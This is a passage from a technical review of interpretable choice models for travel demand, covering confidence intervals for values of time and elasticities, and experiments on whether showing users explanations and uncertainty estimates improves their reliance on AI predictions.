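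A model's stated confidence, like any other probability, needs to be checked for calibration against real choices. Asking the model the same question many times only measures how consistent its answers are. If 95 of 100 answers are "car", travellers with that description may still be evenly split between car and train. Even if a stated confidence of 80% is well calibrated, it applies only to the prediction, and the reason given with it could still be wrong.

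## Choice models that can be read directly, with intervals on their results

A logit needs no separate explanation method, because the coefficients it uses to make predictions also explain them. For example, anyone who knows that an extra euro lowers an option's utility by 0.25 can work out how the model will respond to any change in cost. Estimation software also prints a standard error next to each coefficient, so choice modellers have long had an explanation and its uncertainty in the same table.

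The software finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. If moving the cost coefficient slightly away from −0.25 makes the fit much worse, the data determine it well and its standard error is small. With the standard error of 0.05 used earlier, the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to −0.15. An extra euro in driving costs therefore lowers the odds of choosing car over bus by 22%, with an interval from 14% to 29%.

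### The value of time

Planners often need a ratio of coefficients rather than the coefficients themselves. The value of time, for example, is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. In the running example, this is 0.05 divided by 0.25, or €0.20 a minute, which is €12 an hour. A road scheme that saves travellers a million hours a year would then be valued at €12 million a year.

The usual interval for this ratio comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimates. For a value of time $v = \beta_t / \beta_c$,

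$$\mathrm{SE}(v) \approx |v|\sqrt{\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}_t}{\beta_t}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}_c}{\beta_c}\right)^2 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\beta_t,\beta_c)}{\beta_t\,\beta_c}}$$

The standard errors of 0.005 for time and 0.05 for cost are 10% and 20% of their coefficients. If the covariance is zero, the standard error of the value of time is 22.4% of the estimate, or €2.68 an hour, and the 95% interval is about €6.7 to €17.3 an hour. If the road scheme costs €10 million a year, we can't tell from this survey whether it is worth building. Uncertainty in the cost coefficient accounts for 80% of the variance, so a new survey should vary costs more.

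The covariance can also change the interval. It narrows to €7.9–€16.1 if the errors in the two coefficients have a correlation of 0.5, and widens to €5.8–€18.2 if the correlation is −0.5.

The delta method fails when the cost coefficient may be close to zero, because dividing by a very small number can give almost any result. Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation by finding every value of time that is statistically compatible with the two estimated coefficients. In the example it gives €8.1 to €20.3 an hour, close to the delta method's interval. If the standard error of the cost coefficient were 0.125 instead of 0.05, the delta method would give about €0 to €24 an hour, and Fieller's method about €5.8 to €600. When the interval for the cost coefficient includes zero, the data provide no upper limit on the value of time.

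Both methods also assume that the utility equation is right. In the simulations described earlier, Villarraga and Daziano fitted a logit to partly curved utilities. With 1,000 observations per dataset, its 95% intervals for four ratios of this kind contained the true average 74.5% of the time. With 10,000, they contained it only 62.3% of the time, and only 24% for the worst ratio, because the extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the wrong values.

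### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of black-box models. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches a black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She also rejected the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, such as fares and travel times.

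The strongest reply is that a simple model may be fully transparent and still describe behaviour wrongly. An analyst could have read every coefficient of the logit in the simulation, found small standard errors and still reported the wrong ratio. A flexible network with an imperfect explanation might have come closer to the truth.

Rudin's argument still holds despite this objection if a readable model doesn't have to be linear. An analyst who suspects a nonlinear effect can add a curve to the utility equation, where readers can see it. But the analyst has to know which curves to add, and the equation becomes unreadable with too many curves and interactions. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the shape of the utility function from the data while keeping quantities that a planner can read.

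### Slopes, free and constrained

An early approach, in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018), left the network unconstrained. Wang, Wang and Zhao pointed out that the network's predicted probabilities have slopes, even though it has no meaningful coefficients. Dividing the slope of the driving probability with respect to travel time by its slope with respect to cost gives a value of time. They trained the same network 100 times on 8,418 choices among walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and taking a self-driving car, from a 2017 survey in Singapore.

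The networks were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a linear logit, but the logit was probably a weak benchmark. The logit predicted a driving share of 68.6% in the test data, when the actual share was 44.5%. A logit with a full set of constants should have come much closer.

The networks' predicted shares were close to the actual ones and hardly changed between training runs. For driving, the predicted share averaged 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The slopes were far less stable. On average, a 1% rise in the cost of driving lowered the probability of driving by 1.9%, but the standard deviation across runs was 5.0, so a single network could easily have predicted more driving as the cost rose. In one network, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. Some values of time were negative, which implies that people would pay to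 spend longer travelling.

Training fits a network's probabilities to the trips in the data but does not directly check the slopes between those trips. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging over many training runs, which made most of their results plausible. Their standard deviations cover only the randomness of training and leave out the further variation that another sample of travellers would add.

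Salvadé and Hillel (2024), in *RUMBoost*, constrain the slopes instead. They replace each coefficient in a logit with a curve, so the utility of option $i$ is

$$V_i = c_i + \sum_k g_{ik}(x_{ik})$$

where $c_i$ is the constant and $g_{ik}$ is the curve for variable $k$. Only the option's own attributes and facts about the traveller and trip enter its utility. Each curve is the sum of many tiny decision trees that split once on a single variable, so each tree adds one step to one curve. The software accepts a split on travel time, cost or distance only if utility falls as the variable rises. Because the slope of a staircase is zero or infinite, Salvadé and Hillel then fit a smooth curve through the steps that keeps the same direction throughout.

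The user can see the whole model as a set of charts. On London trips, the curve for driving time is steep at first and then flattens, so an extra minute matters more on a short drive than on a long one. The value of time depends on the trip's duration and cost. For driving, the most common value is about £17.5 an hour, whereas linear models of the same data gave £40. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated benefit of a faster road by more than half.

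Salvadé and Hillel report no interval for the £17.5. They refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data and found that the curves kept their general shape, with the most variation for cycling and rail times. They note that these curves could be used to calculate confidence intervals, but they don't calculate any. An analyst who calculates them should resample whole households, because the roughly 81,000 trips come from only about 17,600 households, and trips by the same household tend to be alike.

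The interval for driving might well be wide. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* uses the same London data but drops the fuel cost of driving because its correlation with trip distance is 0.97. By the measure it reports, overlap with the other variables multiplies the standard error of a linear fuel-cost coefficient by about five. That coefficient is the denominator of the value of time. The constraint in RUMBoost keeps the value of time from being negative, but it can't supply the information that the data lack. The smoothed cost curve also has flat stretches where the value of time isn't finite, and Salvadé and Hillel leave these out of their charts.

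*Beyond i.i.d*, a follow-up by Salvadé and Hillel, applies the same idea to nested logits, in which similar options compete more closely with each other. As before, the curves improved predictions over the matching logits, but there are no intervals on the values of time.

### Networks added to a logit

Other researchers keep the logit's coefficients and add a neural network. *DeepLogit* applies this to public transport routes in Singapore, using smart-card records from a weekday in February 2018. It first estimates an ordinary logit on the logarithms of four policy variables: time in the vehicle, walking time, number of transfers and fare. It then freezes these coefficients and trains a larger model that also uses the land around the stations and the type of fare card.

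The logit's standard errors are very small. For example, the coefficient for time in the vehicle is −2.48, with a standard error of 0.02. But that standard error is for the logit, which is the first model, and the second model makes the predictions. If fast routes tend to run through busy districts, the logit's coefficient may include some of the appeal of those districts, and the second model can't correct this because the coefficient is frozen.

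The fare coefficient has no standard error because the study sets it to −1, so that the other coefficients can be read relative to fare. This is harmless if the model also estimates an overall scale for the utilities. But the study lists only three estimated parameters in the logit, one for each of the other policy variables, so the model appears to have no such scale. In that case, the study assumes how strongly travellers respond to fares instead of estimating it.

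A frozen coefficient may not show the direction of an effect. In one version of the model, which adds squares and products of the inputs, the frozen coefficient for walking time is −2.89, yet for walks of up to 15 minutes, a longer walk makes a route more likely to be chosen. The number of parameters implies that the added terms include squares and products of the policy variables themselves, which can outweigh the frozen coefficient. The most accurate constrained version did not show this reversal. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, but the policy variables bypass it.

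In Villarraga and Daziano's model, the effect of travel time is its coefficient plus the slopes of the network terms. A penalty on the size of those terms helps keep the model close to a logit. Each saved copy of the weights gives a different value of time, and the middle 95% of these values form the interval.

In the simulations, these intervals contained the true ratio about 97% of the time at both sample sizes. Intervals from an ordinary network with the same Bayesian treatment contained it 81% of the time with 1,000 observations and 93% with 10,000. None of the other models in this section has passed a comparable test. The test favoured their model, though, because the simulated utilities had the form it assumes, a linear part plus a smooth curved part.

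On the New York commuting trips, their model gave everyone a positive average value of time, while the median for the ordinary network was negative. But changing the size of the penalty changed these values, and even whether time in a car or on public transport was worth more. An interval computed with one penalty doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing that penalty. Their charts for New York also show how the average value differs between travellers, not how uncertain it is for each one. That spread would remain even with unlimited data, because people differ.

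*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* keeps a logit-style utility but lets the coefficients vary with the traveller's characteristics, partly through small networks. During training, a penalty discourages but does not forbid positive coefficients for burdens such as travel time and fares. The average coefficient had the expected sign for all 22 of these attributes, 11 in a Seoul survey and 11 in the London data.

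The model also learns a graph, with no circular links, of how travellers' characteristics depend on one another. For example, holding a driving licence makes owning a car more likely. When a planner changes one characteristic in a simulation, the software updates those that depend on it before recalculating the choices. The software fits ten versions of the whole model together and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their forecasts.

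### What the constraints cost in accuracy

The table compares each readable model with a logit and a more flexible model on the same data. The first row shows average loss, where lower is better, and the other rows show the share of choices predicted correctly.

| Source | Data | Logit | Readable model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvadé and Hillel | London trips | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.654 |
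| *DeepLogit*, with a transformer | Singapore routes | 75% | 83% | 84% |
| Villarraga and Daziano | 1,000 simulated choices | 72.5% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Villarraga and Daziano | 10,000 simulated choices | 72.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* | Seoul survey | 58.3% | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* | London trips | 74.0% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

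Removing the constraints raises accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The losses in the first row correspond to typical probabilities for the chosen option of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, so they are closer than they look. On this kind of data, Rudin seems to be right that readable models need not be much less accurate.

The gain over a plain logit is less reliable. With 1,000 simulated choices, the logit was slightly ahead, although Villarraga and Daziano describe their model as equal or better at every sample size. The Neural-Bayesian model is about as accurate as a logit, so the only reason to use it would be its treatment of policy changes. The largest gain, eight points in Singapore, required a network to make use of the additional land-use data. A logit with the same data stayed at 75%.

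These models also differ in how much of them a planner can read. A planner can inspect every curve in RUMBoost but only four of the about 3.4 million parameters in the Singapore transformer. Rudin would be unlikely to call the transformer an interpretable model.

### Forecasts for a whole population

Errors in the coefficients hardly matter for one traveller, whose choice is uncertain anyway, but they dominate the forecast share of a large population. For $N$ identical travellers who choose independently, the variance of the share $S$ who drive is

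$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)]}{N}}_{\text{individual choices}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(P)}_{\text{coefficients}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of driving, which is uncertain because the coefficients are. Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. With the standard errors used above, independent errors and a known constant, the standard deviations in percentage points are as follows.

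| Travellers | From individual choices | From coefficients | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 3.8 | 49 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

With 100,000 travellers, the 95% interval for the share of drivers still runs from about 32% to 46%, because every prediction uses the same coefficients.

Some of this error can cancel in a mixed population. If people care less about cost than the model assumes, the model predicts too few drivers among those for whom the car is expensive and too many among those for whom it is cheap. The planner should compute the total share for each of many random draws of the coefficients, as with the SHAP intervals earlier, because adding up separate intervals for each traveller would miss this cancellation.

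Decisions about prices depend on elasticities, which state the percentage change in demand for a 1% change in price. In a logit, the elasticity of option $i$ with respect to its own cost $x_i$ is

$$E_i = \beta_c\, x_i\,(1 - P_i)$$

For the €4 train ticket, this gives an elasticity of −0.70, so a 10% fare rise would lose about 7% of passengers. Over the 95% interval of the cost coefficient, the elasticity runs from −0.43 to −0.97. A small fare rise increases revenue across this whole range, because the elasticity stays between 0 and −1. But at −0.97, a 10% rise would lose the operator almost 10% of its passengers for practically no extra revenue, a risk the planner could not see from the −0.70 estimate alone.

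All these intervals assume a particular model, and if the model's form is wrong, that adds another error shared across all travellers. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* compares its model's forecasts with those of a logit that uses the same variables. For a 20% fare cut on an on-demand bus service in Seoul, the two models predict similar gains for the service, 9.8 and 9.5 percentage points. For free public transport in London, the Neural-Bayesian model predicts a gain of 1.8 points and the logit only 0.7. Their accuracy on London trips differs by only 0.2 points, so a planner has little reason to prefer one forecast on accuracy alone.

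The models also disagree about what would happen if drivers aged 70 or over gave up their licences. The logit predicts that the share of driving would fall by 0.75 points. The Neural-Bayesian model predicts a fall of 1.4 points, partly because it also reduces car ownership. The fall in car ownership is plausible, but the simulation also shortens people's trips, partly through a doubtful chain of links. In the learned graph, having no licence makes an age-based fare concession more likely, and having a concession goes with shorter trips. The study acknowledges that holding a licence does not determine who gets a concession. Eight of the ten fitted versions contain the link between licences and concessions, so the spread between versions is weak evidence of whether that link is real.

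The ten versions also start from the same logit estimates, and the training method is designed to push them apart. Nobody has checked whether the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains the true change 90% of the time. A planner considering free fares in London would do better to report both the logit and Neural-Bayesian forecasts, each with its own interval, than to rely on either range alone.

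## What users gain from seeing both

A planner who receives attributions and intervals along with a forecast may decide no better than one who receives only the forecast. Only experiments on people can show whether an explanation and an uncertainty estimate together help users more than either does alone, and few studies have used a design that could test this.

### Four claimed gains

*Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability* (Seuss, 2021) describes explanation and uncertainty estimation as two sides of the same coin. Seuss expects the combination to give "a more complete picture" and to be worth more than the two used separately. Suggested outputs include a sentence that gives the prediction, its probability and the reason for it, and a heat map with ellipses that mark how uncertain each relevance value is. The paper is a call to action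 and reports no experiments.

If seeing both explanations and uncertainty estimates gives people a fuller picture of the model, they should be able to answer questions that others can't. An experimenter could ask which of two trips the model is more likely to get wrong, and what change would alter each prediction. Uncertainty estimates should help with the first question and explanations with the second, so only people who see both should do well on both questions.

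Another expected benefit is that people's trust will match the model's accuracy. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) predict this for explanations that take uncertainty into account, in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*. To test the prediction, an experimenter would need to compare trust ratings for individual cases with how often the model is right. A rise in average trust would not support it, because trust should fall when the model is poor.

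Förster and colleagues also hope for better decisions, which an experimenter can test by scoring what users decide. Thuy and Benoit want uncertainty estimates to show when to call in a person. An experiment to test this would have to let users hand cases over. If the estimates help, users should hand over the cases the model gets wrong, and the person who receives them should do better than the model.

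All four tests need the same four groups of participants: one sees neither kind of information, one sees only explanations, one sees only uncertainty estimates and one sees both. Suppose the groups' decisions are correct this often:

| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 65% | 70% |
| With explanation | 67% | 72% |

Showing both raises accuracy by 7 points, but 5 of those come from the uncertainty estimate alone. A study that compared only the first and last groups would give the combination credit for all 7. For the whole to exceed the sum of its parts, as Seuss claims, the following quantity must be positive:

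$$Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{explanation}} - Y_{\text{uncertainty}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

The interaction here is 72 − 67 − 70 + 65 = 0, so each kind of information helps by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

People can like an explanation and trust a model without using the model well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may trust a model and act on a wrong prediction, or distrust it but follow it anyway because they have no alternative. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the model's correct predictions and override its wrong ones.

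Most of the reviewed studies ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the model's answer and let them revise theirs. For example, a participant might do this for 100 trips, guessing how each traveller made the trip.

| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of the 20 trips in the second row on which the person switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 10 trips in the third row on which they keep their own answer. Someone who switches on 12 and keeps their own answer on 7 scores 0.6 and 0.7, and ends with 79 right answers if nothing changes in the other rows. Someone who always copies the model scores 1 and 0 and ends with 80. The person who never checks the model's answers would therefore rank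 slightly higher on final accuracy, the measure that the reviewed studies use most.

Raees and Papangelis list interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, including showing users the model's uncertainty and giving explanations based on features or examples. The finding on uncertainty comes from a single study, so it is weak evidence. Interventions that made people work on the problem themselves had better results, such as having them commit to an answer before seeing the model's.

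### Four sources of uncertainty, mostly studied apart

Förster and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on uncertainty in explainable AI, 52 screened from 923 search results and 40 found by following citations. They sorted the papers by the source of the uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method or the human user. In the running example, the survey may have recorded the wrong fare, the cost coefficient may be inaccurate, LIME may give different numbers on a second run, and the planner may not know what a prediction set guarantees.

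The 92 papers mostly treat these sources one at a time, but an error can pass from one stage to the next, for example from a model that extrapolates to the explanation of its prediction. Förster and colleagues also found little evidence on how uncertainty, whether or not users see it, affects trust, reliance and decisions.

The review doesn't show what transport researchers have tried. It covers two digital libraries, for computing and information systems, and twelve AI journals and conferences, none of them about transport, so it could have missed a trial with planners.

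### What uncertainty does without an explanation

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested the effects of showing people a model's confidence and explanations of its individual predictions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in their study, seeing the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust to its performance but was not enough to improve their decisions. Improvement also depended on whether people knew things that could make up for the model's errors. Explanations had no noticeable effect on trust calibration. These findings cover each kind of information separately, so they don't show what one adds to the other.

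Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found that people made better decisions when they were shown a model's uncertainty. Their 445 online participants judged whether people in three public datasets had a high income, were a good credit risk or would pass a course. Each participant made 40 judgements on one dataset, with no help, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty, but never with an explanation.

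Based on the published test statistics, seeing the prediction had a large effect, raising accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations over no help. The uncertainty picture added about 0.27 more, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Few participants did better than the model whose predictions they saw: 7 of 148 with the uncertainty picture and 2 of 150 without it.

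Marusich and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates under favourable conditions. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded how much the model's probability varied across them. Before showing the estimates to anyone, they confirmed that they were good using the true answers, which a planner forecasting next year's travel does not have. The participants also learned after every judgement whether they had been right.

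Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrated probabilities matter to people. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts each and stated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played bank officers deciding on loans. Calibration cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It did not change participants' trust or how closely their actions followed the forecasts.

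The null result is not very surprising. Over 20 days with a stated 80% chance of rain, it rains on 16 days on average if the forecast is calibrated, and on about 14 if the forecast overstates the chance by 9 points. Luck alone typically changes the count by nearly 2 days, so participants could hardly have noticed the difference. With only 30 or 35 people per version, the experiments could also reliably detect only large differences in trust, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more.

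Nizri and colleagues measured behaviour by the correlation between forecasts and actions. Their calibration method never reverses the order of two forecasts, so people who simply react more strongly to higher numbers would show much the same correlation before and after calibration. Those people could still make better decisions with the calibrated numbers, for instance by no longer cancelling plans when rain is unlikely. Like Marusich and colleagues, Nizri and colleagues showed no explanations.

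### What happens when people see an explanation

An explanation might reveal uncertainty without stating it, because users may doubt a prediction if the reasons for it look weak. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (2023) with 659 people who identified handwritten digits and 665 who judged whether reviews were positive. Participants saw the image or text, the model's answer, and either no explanation or one of three styles of explanation. The styles were inductive, deductive and abductive, which roughly mean reasoning from examples, from rules and to the most likely cause.

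The researchers chose cases on which the model's epistemic uncertainty was high or low and varied whether participants saw an explanation, but they showed no one a figure for the uncertainty. The experiment therefore can't show what telling people about it would add. Inductive explanations were the most persuasive, and they led people to follow the model even when it was wrong. The effects of the other two styles varied with the task and the level of uncertainty.

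Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, took the opposite approach and added information about uncertainty to an explanation that every participant had already seen. Participants read about residents of a retirement village and a model that predicted heart disease. A typical explanation was that the resident's blood pressure was fine, but their age and blood fats led to the "at risk" prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to accept the prediction, learned the model's confidence in it, and rated it again.

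The 86 participants whose answers passed the checks relied mainly on the confidence level, which was either 90% or 65%. They rated explanations better in several respects when they included uncertainty information. But Zukerman and Maruf invented the confidence levels to make them easy to compare, so accepting a "90%" prediction was neither right nor wrong. The study measures persuasion and opinion, and it has no group that saw the uncertainty without the explanation.

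*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that explains a model's uncertainty. The method, Unsupervised DeepView, maps a whole dataset, marks the cases on which the model is unsure or easy to fool, and shows examples of certain and uncertain cases. All 196 participants saw accuracy percentages for models that read handwritten digits, and 100 of them also saw the maps.

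| Hypothesis | Result | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map supports trust calibration | More trust in the model designed to be better | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| The map is more satisfying than numbers | No difference | 0.17 | 0.248 |
| The map is more trustworthy than numbers: trust questions | No difference | 0.07 | 0.648 |
| The map is more trustworthy than numbers: mistrust questions | Slightly more mistrust of the map | 0.26 | 0.070 |

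Newen and colleagues call the last result statistically significant, although they had set the threshold at 0.05. If the difference is real, it counts against their hypothesis.

The support for the first hypothesis is also doubtful. Participants compared two models with the same stated accuracy. One had fewer uncertain cases, and it marked untidy digits as uncertain and neat ones as certain. The other had many more uncertain cases and reversed those labels. Of the 85 participants who said what they based their comparison on, 36 named the number of uncertain cases and 29 named the example images. Only the examples could show whether the uncertainty made sense. Anyone who judges by the number of uncertain cases will prefer an overconfident model, such as a mode-choice network that gives every traveller's predicted mode a probability of 0.99.

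This experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of information either, because the map is both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate, and the people without it had neither.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, kept the explanation nearly constant while varying how uncertainty was shown. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer and reasoning. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimate, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw doubtful words highlighted. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

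| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| For each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Scores for each step made people 0.4 standard deviations less sure of their own answers, but people also checked less, clicking on links for 32% of questions compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have let people judge reliability without outside sources. Since accuracy didn't improve, people may equally have assumed from the detailed display that someone had already checked the answers.

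The uncertainty estimates were probably part of the problem. The model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such models are often overconfident even when wrong. The display for reasoning steps also rearranged the answer into a diagram of arguments for and against, so the group using it saw a different explanation as well as more uncertainty information. The study is still the clearest evidence here on what uncertainty estimates add to an explanation, and they changed participants' behaviour without improving their answers.

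### Warnings, practice and handing over

Telling people about a model's weaknesses beforehand might help them use both kinds of information. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied this with 418 people in the UK. Everyone judged 15 predictions about skin lesions, and for each one they saw a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability and a heat map of the image. Only the introduction varied. Some people saw no examples, others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each, and a final group saw one of each plus a warning that blurring or rotating an image could change the result.

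The introduction explained about 5% of the variation in people's trust in single predictions. It had no reliable effect on their answers to a questionnaire about the system as a whole. On three of six performance measures, the gap between trust in single predictions and the model's performance differed between the warned group and the group that saw no examples. The warned group did not differ reliably from the group that saw the same two examples without the warning, so the examples may account for part of the effect.

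Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they never learned the correct diagnoses, so practice probably couldn't have helped. Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, far more than the introduction did. Part of this effect comes from measuring calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance on that person's cases. That distance changes with the model's performance on the set, even if trust stays the same.

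In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), 23 trivia players competed in teams, and each team had two AI teammates. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI teammate's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then made a final choice. The players found out whether they were right, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds.

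Teams of people and AI systems did better than either alone. They missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt a correct AI answer and accepted a misleading one in 1.7% of cases. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by stated confidence was barely better than chance. Explanations that cited particular clues from the question were associated with 12% more teams abandoning a wrong answer. But people were also swayed by quotations and surface similarity, which did not distinguish correct answers, so an unsound explanation could still convince them.

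When one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Planners should be equally wary when two similar models agree.

On other questions, the AI teammates could answer unasked, and a team could mute them and leave the question to its human players. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to calling in a person. Eight of nine teams gained points by muting, and together those eight gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, usually after the AI had already lost the team points. Teams decided before hearing the AI's next answer, so they relied on its record rather than on a confidence score or an explanation for that question. The result supports keeping a visible record of a model's past errors, but it does not test Zhu and colleagues' rule, which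 uses uncertainty to decide whether to show an explanation.

Ventura et al. and Gor et al. always showed confidence and explanations together. None of the experiments from 2023 onwards included all four groups (neither, confidence only, explanations only, and both), so none of them measured whether the combination helps users more than the two separate effects added together.

### How to show the uncertainty

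In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues showed 600 people either a single probability or a range of probabilities. Each was drawn as either a needle on a dial or a plot of dots. Accuracy was practically the same in all four versions, so the extra detail in the range didn't help, at least for yes-or-no questions with a model that people could check after each answer.

Zukerman and Maruf compared stating confidence as a percentage, such as "90%", with stating it as a frequency, such as 180 correct predictions out of 200 for similar people. Participants preferred the frequency. It is also more informative, because the total shows how much evidence the percentage is based on. For example, 18 out of 20 is also 90%, but its 95% interval is about 70% to 97%, compared with 85% to 93% for 180 out of 200.

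For the traveller in the running example, a display could read "Of 200 travellers like you, 78 drove, 61 took the bus and 61 took the train." This shows all three modes and makes it hard to mistake "car" for a near certainty. The software should show such a sentence only if it is based on a count of 200 real travellers. A logit calculates the 0.39 from its coefficients, and can do so even for a trip that nobody in the survey made, so rewriting that figure as "78 of 200" would present a calculation as a count of real people.

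Showing a probability for every option does not guarantee better judgement. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues in which people were given a probability for each possible animal to help them classify pictures. For pictures that were hard to tell apart, the probabilities brought no significant improvement and sometimes made people more sceptical. When three modes have similar probabilities, users would be right to be sceptical of a single predicted mode.

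Nizri and colleagues went further and changed the numbers themselves. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The usual formula is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.71, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. The software therefore exaggerates the probabilities it shows, so that people act as if they had understood the true ones. In both experiments, people's actions followed these adjusted forecasts more closely than forecasts that were only calibrated, but their stated trust did not change.

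Adjusting displayed probabilities to correct for how people perceive them might suit an app that gives one traveller one probability, but it would be harmful in a planning tool. To make 80% feel like 80%, the software has to display about 91%. A planner who added up the displayed figures for 1,000 travellers who each have an 80% chance of driving would expect 910 drivers instead of 800.

### From single cases to forecast shares

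The experiments above asked people to judge cases one at a time, usually with a right answer to each. None involved planners or choice models. Their results apply most directly to an analyst who reviews individual predictions, or to the user of an app. Even there, predicting travel differs from reading digits, because someone who follows a calibrated prediction of "car" that turns out wrong could not necessarily have avoided the error through better judgement.

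A planner who acts on a forecast share can't simply accept or reject it. A better measure of reliance is weight of advice, which Raees and Papangelis list among the measures in use. It is the fraction of the way that a person moves from their own first estimate to the model's:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's forecast} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the planner's errors and the model's are independent and neither is biased, the best weight is

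$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{planner}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{planner}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose a planner expects 50% of travellers to drive, with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points. The model forecasts 39%, with the standard deviation of 3.8 points calculated earlier for a large population. The best weight is 0.8, which gives a final estimate of about 41%. If the model's standard deviation were also 7.6 points, the weight would be 0.5 and the estimate 44.5%. To choose between these weights, the planner needs an interval for the forecast share. An experimenter could widen the stated interval for half the planners and see whether they move less towards the forecast.

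Uncertainty can also change a decision when the forecast stays the same. The model predicts a bus share of 30.5%, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points due to coefficient errors. If a passenger without a place costs the operator three times as much as an empty place, the cheapest plan covers the 75th percentile of demand. For 100,000 travellers, that means about 32,900 places instead of 30,500. The four pictures that made no difference to yes-or-no answers could matter here, because the planner can't work out this number from a single probability.

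That calculation doesn't use the explanation, but the explanation could show that the calculation is unsafe to rely on. Standard errors don't account for mistakes in the model's form. If an attribution shows that higher fares make the bus more attractive in the model, the planner should distrust the forecast, however narrow its interval. This is the most plausible way for the combination to be worth more than its parts, because the planner can use the explanation to help identify an unsound model and the interval to judge how far to rely on a sound one. The experiments above did not test this possibility.

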